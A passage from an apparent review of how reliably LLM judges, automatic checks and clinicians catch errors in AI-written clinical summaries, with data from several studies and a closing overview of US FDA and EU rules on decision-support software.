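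Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician rests on a comparison that favours VeriFact, because a majority label is more stable than one person's label. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one clinician in three differs from the majority. Clinicians would therefore differ from the majority about half as often as from each other, which gives them roughly 94% agreement with the majority on claims and 92% on sentences. This estimate slightly favours the clinicians, since their own votes helped set the standard. It suggests that VeriFact did about as well as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

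VeriFact did less well on summaries written by doctors, where its best agreement was 64.9% for claims and 66.8% for sentences. The doctors had used information missing from the dataset's notes, such as bedside conversations. Much of the disagreement was about whether a statement was "not supported" or "not addressed", and agreement rose to about 79% when the team merged those two labels. A clinician who edits a model's draft could cause the same problem by adding something true that the notes don't contain.

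The clinicians disagreed most about errors. Among single claims in the model-written summaries that at least one clinician had called "not supported", agreement was 34.0%. This figure is low partly because the selection excludes every claim that all three accepted. But it is also close to the figure expected if nearly all of these claims had drawn an objection from only one clinician. The error rate a team measures could therefore depend heavily on which clinician's labels it uses.

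VeriFact's agreement on claims fell from 88.8% with 50 retrieved statements to 70.9% with five. A pipeline like MIND can avoid this problem because all the findings for one insight fit easily into a prompt.

### A causal claim that passed

One of VeriFact's published examples closely resembles "driving her low mood". The claim was that a patient's altered mental state resulted from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone. A nurse had recorded that he took the Ambien, but two excerpts from physicians' notes attributed his mental state to infection.

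The judge rejected the claim and cited the infection when the software listed the seven excerpts by relevance, but accepted the claim when the software listed the same excerpts by date. Its only stated reason for accepting it was that the patient had taken Ambien instead of methadone, which is evidence that the event happened but not that it affected his mental state.

Average scores would not show this kind of reversal. In VeriFact's best retrieval set-up, agreement on claims was 86.0% when excerpts were ordered by relevance and 88.8% when they were ordered by date. For sleep and mood findings, it would be safer to have code detect causal wording such as "driving", "because of" and "due to" and treat it as uncheckable, whatever label the judge gives. The judge would still be useful for catching causal wording that the code missed.

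### When high accuracy hides missed errors

Munnangi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of seven clinical experts, who labelled 1,036 pairs of texts. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 86.7% of the pairs. It accepted 96.1% of the claims that the experts considered entailed but rejected only 64.7% of the others, so more than a third of the unsupported claims passed.

The paper's terms can obscure this result because "entailed" is the positive label. Its *sensitivity* of 96.1% is therefore the share of supported claims that the judge recognises. A team that wants to catch errors needs the *specificity*, the share of unsupported claims that the judge recognises, which is 64.7%.

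Results on general benchmarks don't necessarily carry over to clinical text. Llama 3 8B recognised 97.6% of the entailed pairs in SNLI, a set of everyday sentences, but only 44.7% in a development set of clinical notes. Newer models will probably judge better than these 2024 models, but how much better can only be measured on the system's own narratives.

Judging with a language model is cheap. GPT-4o labelled 987,266 pairs for about $10,200, or roughly one cent each, even though many pairs included a whole clinical note.

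### Panels and shared blind spots

Using several judges can reduce the effect of individual mistakes. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, had five models from different developers vote on whether research abstracts supported the facts in their summaries. Most of the model-written summaries were about prostate cancer. The panel agreed best with a panel of human experts when four of the five models had to accept a fact. The kappa between the two panels was then 0.67, compared with 0.43 between individual experts and 0.40 between individual models.

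As with VeriFact, the first figure compares two group decisions and the others compare individuals, so the panel was not necessarily better than an expert. The researchers also chose the four-vote rule using the same data, so agreement would probably be lower on new summaries. Still, adding models reduced the share of facts that the panel accepted but the experts considered hallucinations.

The panel flagged an average of 9.6% of facts in the model-written scientific summaries and 40.6% in plain-language summaries by human authors. Stenzl and colleagues think the human authors added context to help lay readers. The two sets of summaries covered different papers, so these rates are not a direct comparison of human and machine accuracy.

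A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of unsupported claims. All three will miss an unsupported claim 0.1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same claims. Models that learned from similar text may all associate short sleep with low mood, so they could all accept the faulty sentence.

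The risk of a shared blind spot is greatest when one model both writes and judges. In VeriFact, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims. Chung and colleagues gave it a different prompt for each task but did not try another model as the judge, so their results don't show how much this matters. In Stenzl and colleagues' study, all five judge models had also written some of the summaries. Using a judge from a different developer than the writer's is a sensible precaution, though it does not guarantee independence.

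Judges may also be biased towards the first of two answers or the longer one, according to Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*. Their system, built at NHS England, creates artificial hospital notes. One model checks each note against the planned events and can rewrite it, and a judge scores the match from 1 to 5. Poulett and colleagues improved the notes after several rounds of feedback from clinicians, but they do not report whether the clinicians agreed with the judge's scores. An average score also does not show which claim is wrong.

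### The menstrual health study

Ayadi and colleagues combine an entailment model, coded rules and a language model judge, and their results depend heavily on how each measure is designed. A program generated the study's 500 artificial one-day records so that menstrual cycle phase affected sleep, and both affected resting heart rate. It then hid some fields to imitate different users, from people who log very little to people with advanced wearables.

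GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4-mini each summarised every record in three set-ups, producing 4,500 summaries. The first set-up was a simple request for a friendly summary. The second added grounding instructions, such as using only the record, hedging uncertain points and not suggesting a diagnosis. The third also retrieved up to three plain-language definitions of medical terms.

The table gives the average over the three models. All five measures run from 0 to 1.

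| Measure | Method | Simple request | Grounding instructions | Instructions and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Entailment model | 0.242 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Uncertain points stated as definite | Keyword rules | 0.297 | 0.263 | 0.248 |
| Summaries with an unsupported diagnosis | Software that finds disease names | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Omitted fields | Entailment model, with the summary as the premise | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.194 |
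| Alarming tone | Language model judge | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.186 |

Two of these measures needed correction. The entailment model originally compared every claim with the patient's record alone. In the third set-up, it therefore marked a correct definition of heart rate variability as unsupported, even though the prompt had supplied that definition. The team then changed the check to also accept claims that the retrieved definitions entailed.

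That correction is reasonable, but it applied only to the third set-up. If GPT-4o correctly defined a term from memory in either of the other two, the definition still counted as an error. The fall from 0.188 to 0.178 is therefore weak evidence that retrieval helped, because the first figure comes from a stricter test. Results also varied by model, with GPT-4o improving from 0.186 to 0.152 and Phi-4-mini worsening from 0.212 to 0.220.

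The diagnosis measure initially flagged many more unsupported diagnoses, but nearly all of them were mentions of "pregnancy" or "ectopic pregnancy" in explanations of fertility and ovulation. After the team excluded these two terms, no model exceeded 0.6% in any set-up. However, the measure would then also miss a summary that wrongly suggested the user was pregnant.

The other measures also have weaknesses. The number of uncertain points per summary rose from 1.17 to 2.70, so the number stated too definitely may have risen even though the share fell. The omission measure can penalise a model for explaining a reading in its own words. Phi-4-mini, which wrote the most discursive summaries, omitted 26.4% of fields by this measure with the simple request and 28.6% in the third set-up. The tone score doesn't account for whether alarm would be justified, so a lower score is not always better.

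Grounding also made the summaries harder to read. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade a reader needs, based on the length of words and sentences. It averaged 8.6 for the simple request, 10.6 with instructions and 11.0 with definitions. GPT-4o's summaries grew from 4.8 to 8.7 sentences, and the number of medical terms rose from 16.6 to 32.3. This could discourage patients from reading the summaries, though it would matter less to psychiatrists.

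The formula doesn't measure whether a reader knows a word. It scores "ptosis", the medical term for a drooping eyelid, as easier than "congratulations" because it has fewer syllables. Some of the increase may therefore come from definitions that make the text easier to understand.

No one validated the five measures against human judgements, so their scores could be far from the true values. For example, a checker with GPT-4o's error rates from *FactEHR* would report 24.2% unsupported claims if the true share were about 33%, and 18.8% if it were about 25%. Instructions would still appear to help in this case. But if the checker made more mistakes on one style of writing than on another, even the ranking of the set-ups could be wrong.

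### Base rates

A checker's usefulness depends on how common errors are. Suppose 30 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims and passes 95% of supported ones. It catches 27 of the unsupported claims and misses three. It also wrongly flags about 49 of the 970 supported claims, so only 27 of its roughly 76 flags are correct.

The second column of this table repeats the calculation with the rates that Munnangi and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

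| Result for 1,000 claims, 3% of them unsupported | 90% caught, 95% passed | GPT-4o: 64.7% caught, 96.1% passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 27 | 19 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 3 | 11 |
| False alarms | 49 | 38 |
| Flags that are right | 36% | 34% |
| Chance that a 20-claim narrative has a missed error | 6% | 19% |

The last row assumes that errors are independent. The first checker misses three errors in 1,000 claims, so the chance that a 20-claim narrative contains at least one missed error is 1 − (1 − 0.003)²⁰, or about 6%. Without any checker, 46% of narratives would contain an unsupported claim.

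In practice, errors may cluster in the same narrative. If a model misreads the 4.1-hour night as a lasting change, it might repeat the mistake in several claims. Fewer narratives would then contain a missed error, but those that did would often contain more than one.

The first checker would also raise at least one false alarm in about 63% of 20-claim narratives. This would be a burden if a clinician had to review every flag, but much less of one if the system automatically replaced flagged claims with template sentences.

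A checker's flags are right more often on a test set with many errors than on narratives with few. In the sample that clinical experts labelled for *FactEHR*, about 30% of the pairs were not entailed, and 87.8% of GPT-4o's flags were right. If only 3% of claims were unsupported and GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same, 34% of its flags would be right. Teams should therefore report what share of unsupported claims the checker catches and what share of supported claims it passes, then recalculate how often a flag would be right for their own narratives.

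### How many claims to check

A test that finds no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate after n claims with no errors is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). The limit is about 3% for 100 claims and 0.3% for 1,000.

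Measuring how many errors a checker misses takes more work, because only unsupported claims count towards the sample. To show that a checker misses at most 10% of them, a team must test it on about 30 unsupported claims, and it must catch them all. If it misses one, the team needs about 46. When 3% of claims are unsupported, clinicians would have to read about 1,000 claims to find 30. To show that the checker misses at most 1%, they would have to read about 10,000.

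In the study by Chung and colleagues, clinicians spent 1,618 hours giving 13,290 statements three labels each, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that speed, two clinicians would need about 81 hours in total to label 1,000 claims each. Comparing a short sentence with a few findings should be much faster than searching a hospital record.

The claims should come from many patients, because 20 claims from one narrative may share the same mistake. The team should also count causal claims separately. If only ten of the unsupported claims in the sample named a cause, a checker that caught all ten could still miss about one in four unsupported causal claims in other narratives.

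## What clinicians gain, and whether they catch errors

If the automatic checks miss an unsupported claim, the clinician is the last person who can catch it. The user studies of MIND and similar systems mostly measured whether clinicians liked the text. Evidence on whether clinicians notice errors comes mainly from experiments with other AI-written documents, such as messages to patients.

### What clinicians asked for

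Zou and colleagues designed MIND with three psychiatrists, a clinical psychologist and a research psychologist. Over two months they met each expert separately for about an hour at a time. One designer led the discussion while another changed the prototype as they talked.

The first prototype was mostly charts, and the experts found it overwhelming. Three of the five stressed that they preferred text. They thought charts were powerful but less familiar, and wanted them as supporting detail. The next version had more text but scattered it across the screen. The third grouped the statements into a story, but it had so many statements that the experts asked for better navigation. The final design put short statements on cards, with filters to sort them and charts one click away.

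The experts also wanted the first screen to show only selected data, because back-to-back appointments leave little time to read. This is reasonable, but it makes omissions unavoidable and gives the system more influence over what the clinician sees.

One expert wanted the AI's suggestions phrased in non-diagnostic terms, and another would let it recommend activities for a patient only with the clinician's approval. The experts also worried that ready-made insights would discourage clinicians from thinking about the data themselves. To prevent this, they proposed linking every insight to the raw data so that a clinician could challenge it.

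Professionals in cardiac rehabilitation had similar wishes. In *Exploring Human-AI Interaction with Patient-Generated Health Data Sensemaking for Cardiac Risk Reduction*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues describe a dashboard they designed with five such professionals, who wanted trends, averages, anomalies, highest and lowest values, and a comparison with World Health Organization guidelines on physical activity. Apart from the guidelines, this is close to MIND's list of findings. The team also wrote its prompts to prevent medical recommendations and exercise prescriptions.

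### MIND against a plainer dashboard

Zou and colleagues then asked 16 licensed mental health clinicians, none of whom had helped with the design, to compare MIND with a dashboard called FACT. Both used the same data and pipeline and looked similar, but FACT put questionnaires, sensor data, notes and transcripts in four separate tabs, each with its own descriptions and charts. The comparison therefore tested the combined narrative, not the value of the underlying findings.

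The clinicians reviewed two simulated patients, Lucy and Gabriella, whose records combined sensor data from real people with notes and transcripts based on training videos and mock sessions. Each clinician imagined a fourth appointment with a patient they had last seen a month earlier. They had six minutes with each dashboard and then summarised the patient's condition aloud. The team varied the order of the dashboards and which patient appeared on each. Afterwards, the clinicians rated both dashboards from 1 to 7 on ten questions.

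| Question | MIND | FACT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals hidden insights | 5.75 | 3.93 | < 0.001 |
| Supports clinical decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 | 0.004 |
| Clinically relevant | 6.13 | 6.13 | 0.438 |
| Trustworthy | 5.93 | 5.87 | 0.922 |
| Easy to interpret | 5.63 | 5.13 | 0.180 |
| Efficient for reviewing a patient | 5.94 | 4.81 | 0.006 |
| Integrates different types of data | 5.94 | 3.94 | < 0.001 |
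| Cohesive | 5.50 | 4.31 | 0.004 |
| Could save time | 6.25 | 4.69 | < 0.001 |
| Helps communication with patients | 6.38 | 5.13 | 0.004 |

All 16 participants preferred MIND. Differences on seven of the ten questions were significant, and six would remain so after a Bonferroni correction. Perceived workload did not differ significantly, and overall usability was similar. Two participants thought MIND was crowded or had too much text, and two others complained about the amount of clicking.

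However, the study did not measure whether MIND improved anyone's decisions. To encourage natural behaviour, the researchers told participants that the summaries would not be graded. The score for saving time also reflects participants' impressions, since everyone had the same six minutes with each dashboard. Clinicians' preferences can be a poor guide to their performance. In the neonatal experiment that preceded BT-45, most staff preferred graphs but chose better actions with human-written text.

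The study did not test error detection either. Nobody planted errors, and two clinicians had already approved the content. This also makes the equal trust ratings hard to interpret. MIND's insights had gone through more language model steps than the separate findings in FACT, and each step could have introduced an error. Participants may have trusted the two systems equally because there were few errors or because they didn't notice them.

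The participants also had unusually positive attitudes towards AI, averaging 8.06 out of 10 on an attitude scale. Zou and colleagues found no sign that attitude affected the ratings, but the lowest attitude score was 5.75, so the study provides little evidence of how a sceptic would rate MIND.

### Adding summaries to charts

In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text more cleanly, because their participants saw the same charts with and without AI summaries. The 16 participants worked in cardiovascular rehabilitation and physical activity counselling. Each reviewed a year of data on six invented people at risk of heart disease, three with summaries and three without. The data covered activity, sedentary time, blood pressure and sleep. Participants spent about five to seven minutes on each person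 and adjusted that person's exercise plan.

| Measure | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 24.5 | 27.4 |
| Usability (0–100) | 90.6 | 85.9 |
| Confidence in the plan (1–5) | 4.38 | 4.27 |

The differences in workload and usability were not significant, and confidence was about the same. Yet 15 of the 16 participants said the summaries were valuable. A study with 16 participants could easily miss a modest benefit. The participants were also good at reading charts, scoring 9.47 out of 12 on a test, so they may have needed the text less than other clinicians would. One said the summaries made little difference to them personally but would be very useful to general practitioners.

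The summaries did change how people read. Many read the text first and then looked at the charts to confirm it, which saves effort but may make errors harder to see. Suppose the invented patient's psychiatrist reads "Sleep is steadily worsening" and then opens the chart. The line starts at 7.4 hours and ends at 4.1, so a quick glance would seem to confirm the sentence. She would have to look at the nights in between to see that the decline was not steady.

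In the second part of the study, participants could ask a language model questions about one person's data and request charts. They particularly liked being able to do analyses they didn't have the skills to do themselves. One was impressed to get a graph in under a minute. Another said they might not look at the raw data at all, which would remove the main way to catch a mistake.

Participants also wanted the summaries to include more analysis. One suggested reporting whether blood pressure was worse in weeks with less exercise. Another, though, trusted AI with averages but would probably not ask it for correlations. That caution seems justified, because linking exercise to blood pressure requires much more evidence than reporting an average, and readers may take the link as causal.

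In this system the language model also produced the statistics. After the study, the team generated 35 new summaries and compared the averages in them with the data. The mean difference was 3.96% and the median 0.47%, so most averages were nearly exact but a few were well off. During the study, one participant noticed that a summary had assigned a stage of high blood pressure to someone whose readings did not reach the cutoffs, but still found the summaries helpful. Checking averages would miss this kind of error, but a simple threshold rule would catch it. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, and one report isn't enough to estimate how many.

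Participants who trusted the summaries more were also more confident in their exercise plans (correlation 0.46). Pakianathan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants relied on the summaries. They may be right, but people who tend to give high ratings would produce the same correlation, and they did not score the quality of the plans.

### Narratives for patients

Patients are less able than clinicians to spot errors, so narratives written for them need more protection. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, tested narratives about heart ultrasound scans at a hospital in Xiamen, China. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote each narrative from the patient's history, diagnosis, previous scan and current findings. The narratives explained the results in plain language, compared them with the previous scan and addressed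 patients' likely worries.

Two clinicians first scored reports on 60 past cases. Their average score was 4.82 out of 5 for data accuracy but only 3.92 for the reasonableness of the recommendations. This fits other studies, where models report the data better than they interpret it. Only one report contained a hallucination, in which the model concluded from an isolated conduction abnormality that the patient needed a pacemaker. One hallucination in 60 reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

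The team then gave reports to 100 patients and 85 relatives. A clinician reviewed every report first, so the results don't apply to the model's unchecked output. Average ratings for understanding, answers to concerns, knowledge and relief of anxiety ranged from 4.29 to 4.59 out of 5. Patients' anxiety rose after they received the conventional report and fell after they read the plain-language one.

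Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this sequence does not show that the narrative reduced anxiety. Every patient received the conventional report first, and there was no comparison group, so anxiety might have fallen anyway as the initial shock wore off. Lower anxiety also doesn't show that the patient understood the result correctly, since a report that wrongly told a patient with a failing heart that all was well would probably reduce anxiety a great deal.

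### Trusting a link and using it

MIND's main aid for catching errors is the panel behind each card. The panel repeats the insight at the top, then lists the findings, each beside a chart that marks the relevant feature, such as an average or a trend line. The relevant passages from notes and transcripts appear below the findings, highlighted within the full text so that the clinician can read the context.

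Four participants said that being able to open this panel strengthened their trust. One said they would generally trust the AI "as long as I can check the raw data myself". Such trust is sensible if people do check, but the panel could also reassure someone who never opens it. Zou and colleagues report that most participants checked the data, though the participants were thinking aloud in front of researchers and reviewing one patient at a time. Clinicians with a full day of appointments may check less.

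Two participants appeared to trust the AI too much. One, who said "I trust AI fully," had under four years of experience and the highest possible score for attitude to AI. The other had more than ten years of experience and one of the lowest attitude scores in the group. Two people are too few to support a general conclusion, but neither experience nor a less favorable attitude to AI seems to reliably prevent excessive trust.

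### Experiments with faulty drafts

Planting errors in AI-written text is a direct way to test whether clinicians catch them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues that did this. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before "sending" the replies.

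Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65–75%) failed to deal adequately with each error, and that 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe, so clinicians' impressions are weak evidence that a system is safe.

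The messages were simulated, and physicians may take more care with real patients. But more than one in five drafts contained an error, and readers might become less watchful if errors were much rarer, as they should be in a good system.

In MIND, clinicians can similarly select insights and have the system draft a message to the patient. One participant also wanted to use this feature to write clinical notes. If the psychiatrist selected "Poor sleep is driving her low mood", the claim could reach the patient without its links to the data.

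Detection also depends on the type of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial that analysed 117 discharges from a paediatric emergency department. For 58 of them, a language model drafted the documents and a doctor reviewed them. The doctors edited 48 of these drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). Reviewers judged that none of the discrepancies left in the final physician-facing records were seriously consequential, though 58 drafts are too few to rule out a rare dangerous error.

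The doctors could probably recognise an event that never happened because they had just seen the child. A wrong expansion is harder to spot because it replaces a real entry with a plausible one. "Steadily worsening" is more like a wrong expansion, because it misdescribes a real drop in sleep. The psychiatrist also has no memory of her patient's nights to compare it with. The high detection rate for additions may therefore not apply to sensor data, where a clinician can recognise many errors only by opening the chart.

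### Omissions and edited drafts

Omissions are hard for readers to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, bases this conclusion on simulation studies. It also cites evidence that human review can be very effective, cutting the share of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and these are probably easier to notice than a fluent false statement.

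The Stanford pilot of AI discharge summaries seems more encouraging. Physicians reported omissions in 25% of summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% of summaries as having no potential for harm, according to TechTarget. The researchers described the omissions as identifiable during review, but physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so the 25% figure can't show how many they missed.

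Approval rates have the same limitation, because a doctor could approve a fluent summary that leaves out an allergy. Imperial College London describes a study in which 12 doctors reviewed summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing who or what had written them. They approved 92% of GPT-4o-mini's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those by clinicians. This is good evidence that doctors found the AI's summaries acceptable, but it doesn't rule out such omissions.

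Editing can remove useful content. In a South Korean study described by the urgent care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians produced notes for 50 patient cases both manually and by editing AI drafts. The edited notes scored higher for completeness than the manual notes (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5), but lower than the unedited drafts (4.34). Some of the deleted details may have been unnecessary, and a more complete note isn't always better. Still, developers need to compare both the draft and the edited note with the source to know whether editing improved the text, because measuring only the draft or the amount of editing won't show this.

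### Directing attention to doubtful claims

Clinicians may not have time to check every statement. If a dashboard shows 12 statements and comparing each one with its charts takes 20 seconds, checking them all would take four of the five minutes available before a visit.

The system could instead highlight the statements that an automatic checker flags as possibly unsupported. If 3% of statements were unsupported, a checker that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 0.9 statements per dashboard. The clinician would spend about 18 seconds per dashboard, on average, checking them. The checker would miss an unsupported statement on about one dashboard in 28.

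This calculation assumes that the clinician examines every flag carefully and judges it correctly. But most of the flags would be false alarms, and clinicians might learn to dismiss them. They might also treat the absence of a flag as approval and stop reading the other statements critically. Zou and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty cues, such as confidence scores or descriptions in words, but did not test any. A trial would need errors planted in both flagged and unflagged statements, because highlighting could help clinicians catch more of the flagged errors while causing them to miss more of the unflagged ones.

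Warnings about the data are safer to start with, because rules can produce them without judging what a sentence means. The invented patient's card could carry the label "6 nights; possible sensor fault on night 12", which a clinician could read in a second or two without clicking. It would also help with errors in the data themselves, such as those caused by a dead watch battery. In the cardiac study, one participant asked for a warning that AI-generated text might be wrong, and another asked for links from each summary to its chart. A general warning is easy to add, but it would be the same for a reliable average and a cause the model made up, so readers would soon have little reason to look at it.

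Designers could also require clinicians to open the evidence before copying an insight into a note or message. Some of MIND's users already disliked the clicking, so it would make sense to require this only for flagged statements and those that name a cause. Clinicians would then see the evidence just before an error could spread beyond the dashboard, when catching it is most useful.

The time clinicians spend reviewing AI drafts can cancel the time they save on writing. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial with 17 physicians in Kyoto, editing AI drafts of discharge summaries was on average 59 seconds faster than writing from scratch. The 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, so there may have been no saving. Referral letters took longer with the drafts. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians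 took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) raises the same concern about patient messages, after an analysis of 146,000 conversations at a rural health system.

A card of fewer than 15 words should take much less time to check than a discharge summary. But these results are a reason to measure the total time spent reading and checking over a whole appointment before concluding that a narrative saves time.

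### US rules on decision support

In the US, software that helps clinicians make decisions may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets all four of these criteria, which McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* sets out:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
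2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a decision about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the version the FDA issued on January 29, 2026 replaced one from January 6, which had replaced the 2022 guidance.

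A system like MIND might not meet the first criterion. The guidance distinguishes a signal or pattern from a single, discrete measurement, according to the National Law Review. One blood pressure reading is a discrete measurement, but MIND looks for trends and outliers in weeks of sensor readings, which seems much closer to analysing a pattern. The outcome could also depend on whether a consumer watch counts as a signal acquisition system. If it does, clear explanations and links to the data would not exempt MIND, because software has to meet every criterion to be exempt.

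To allow independent review, the software should describe its inputs and their quality, and explain its methods, validation and limitations in plain language. Its output should include enough patient information for a clinician to assess the recommendation. MIND's charts and note passages would help meet these expectations, but its template sentences would not, because they don't show how much data they are based on.

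The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of the process the software automates. This is sensible, because a link to the evidence is little use to a clinician with no time to open it. But the criterion concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, not how often they do it. The physicians who sent faulty messages, for example, could have corrected every one. A developer could therefore meet the legal test and still need an experiment with planted errors to find out whether clinicians catch them in practice.

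The exemption also applies only to software for health professionals. A system that sends its narratives directly to patients would probably not qualify.

### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. It covers software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, which requires an assessment by an outside body. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Calling MIND's output "insights" instead of diagnoses would not necessarily exempt it from these rules, because its stated purpose is to inform clinical decisions.

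The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that needs such an outside assessment. Its article on human oversight requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. The European Commission proposed amendments to both laws in late 2025, so developers need to check which requirements and deadlines are now in force.
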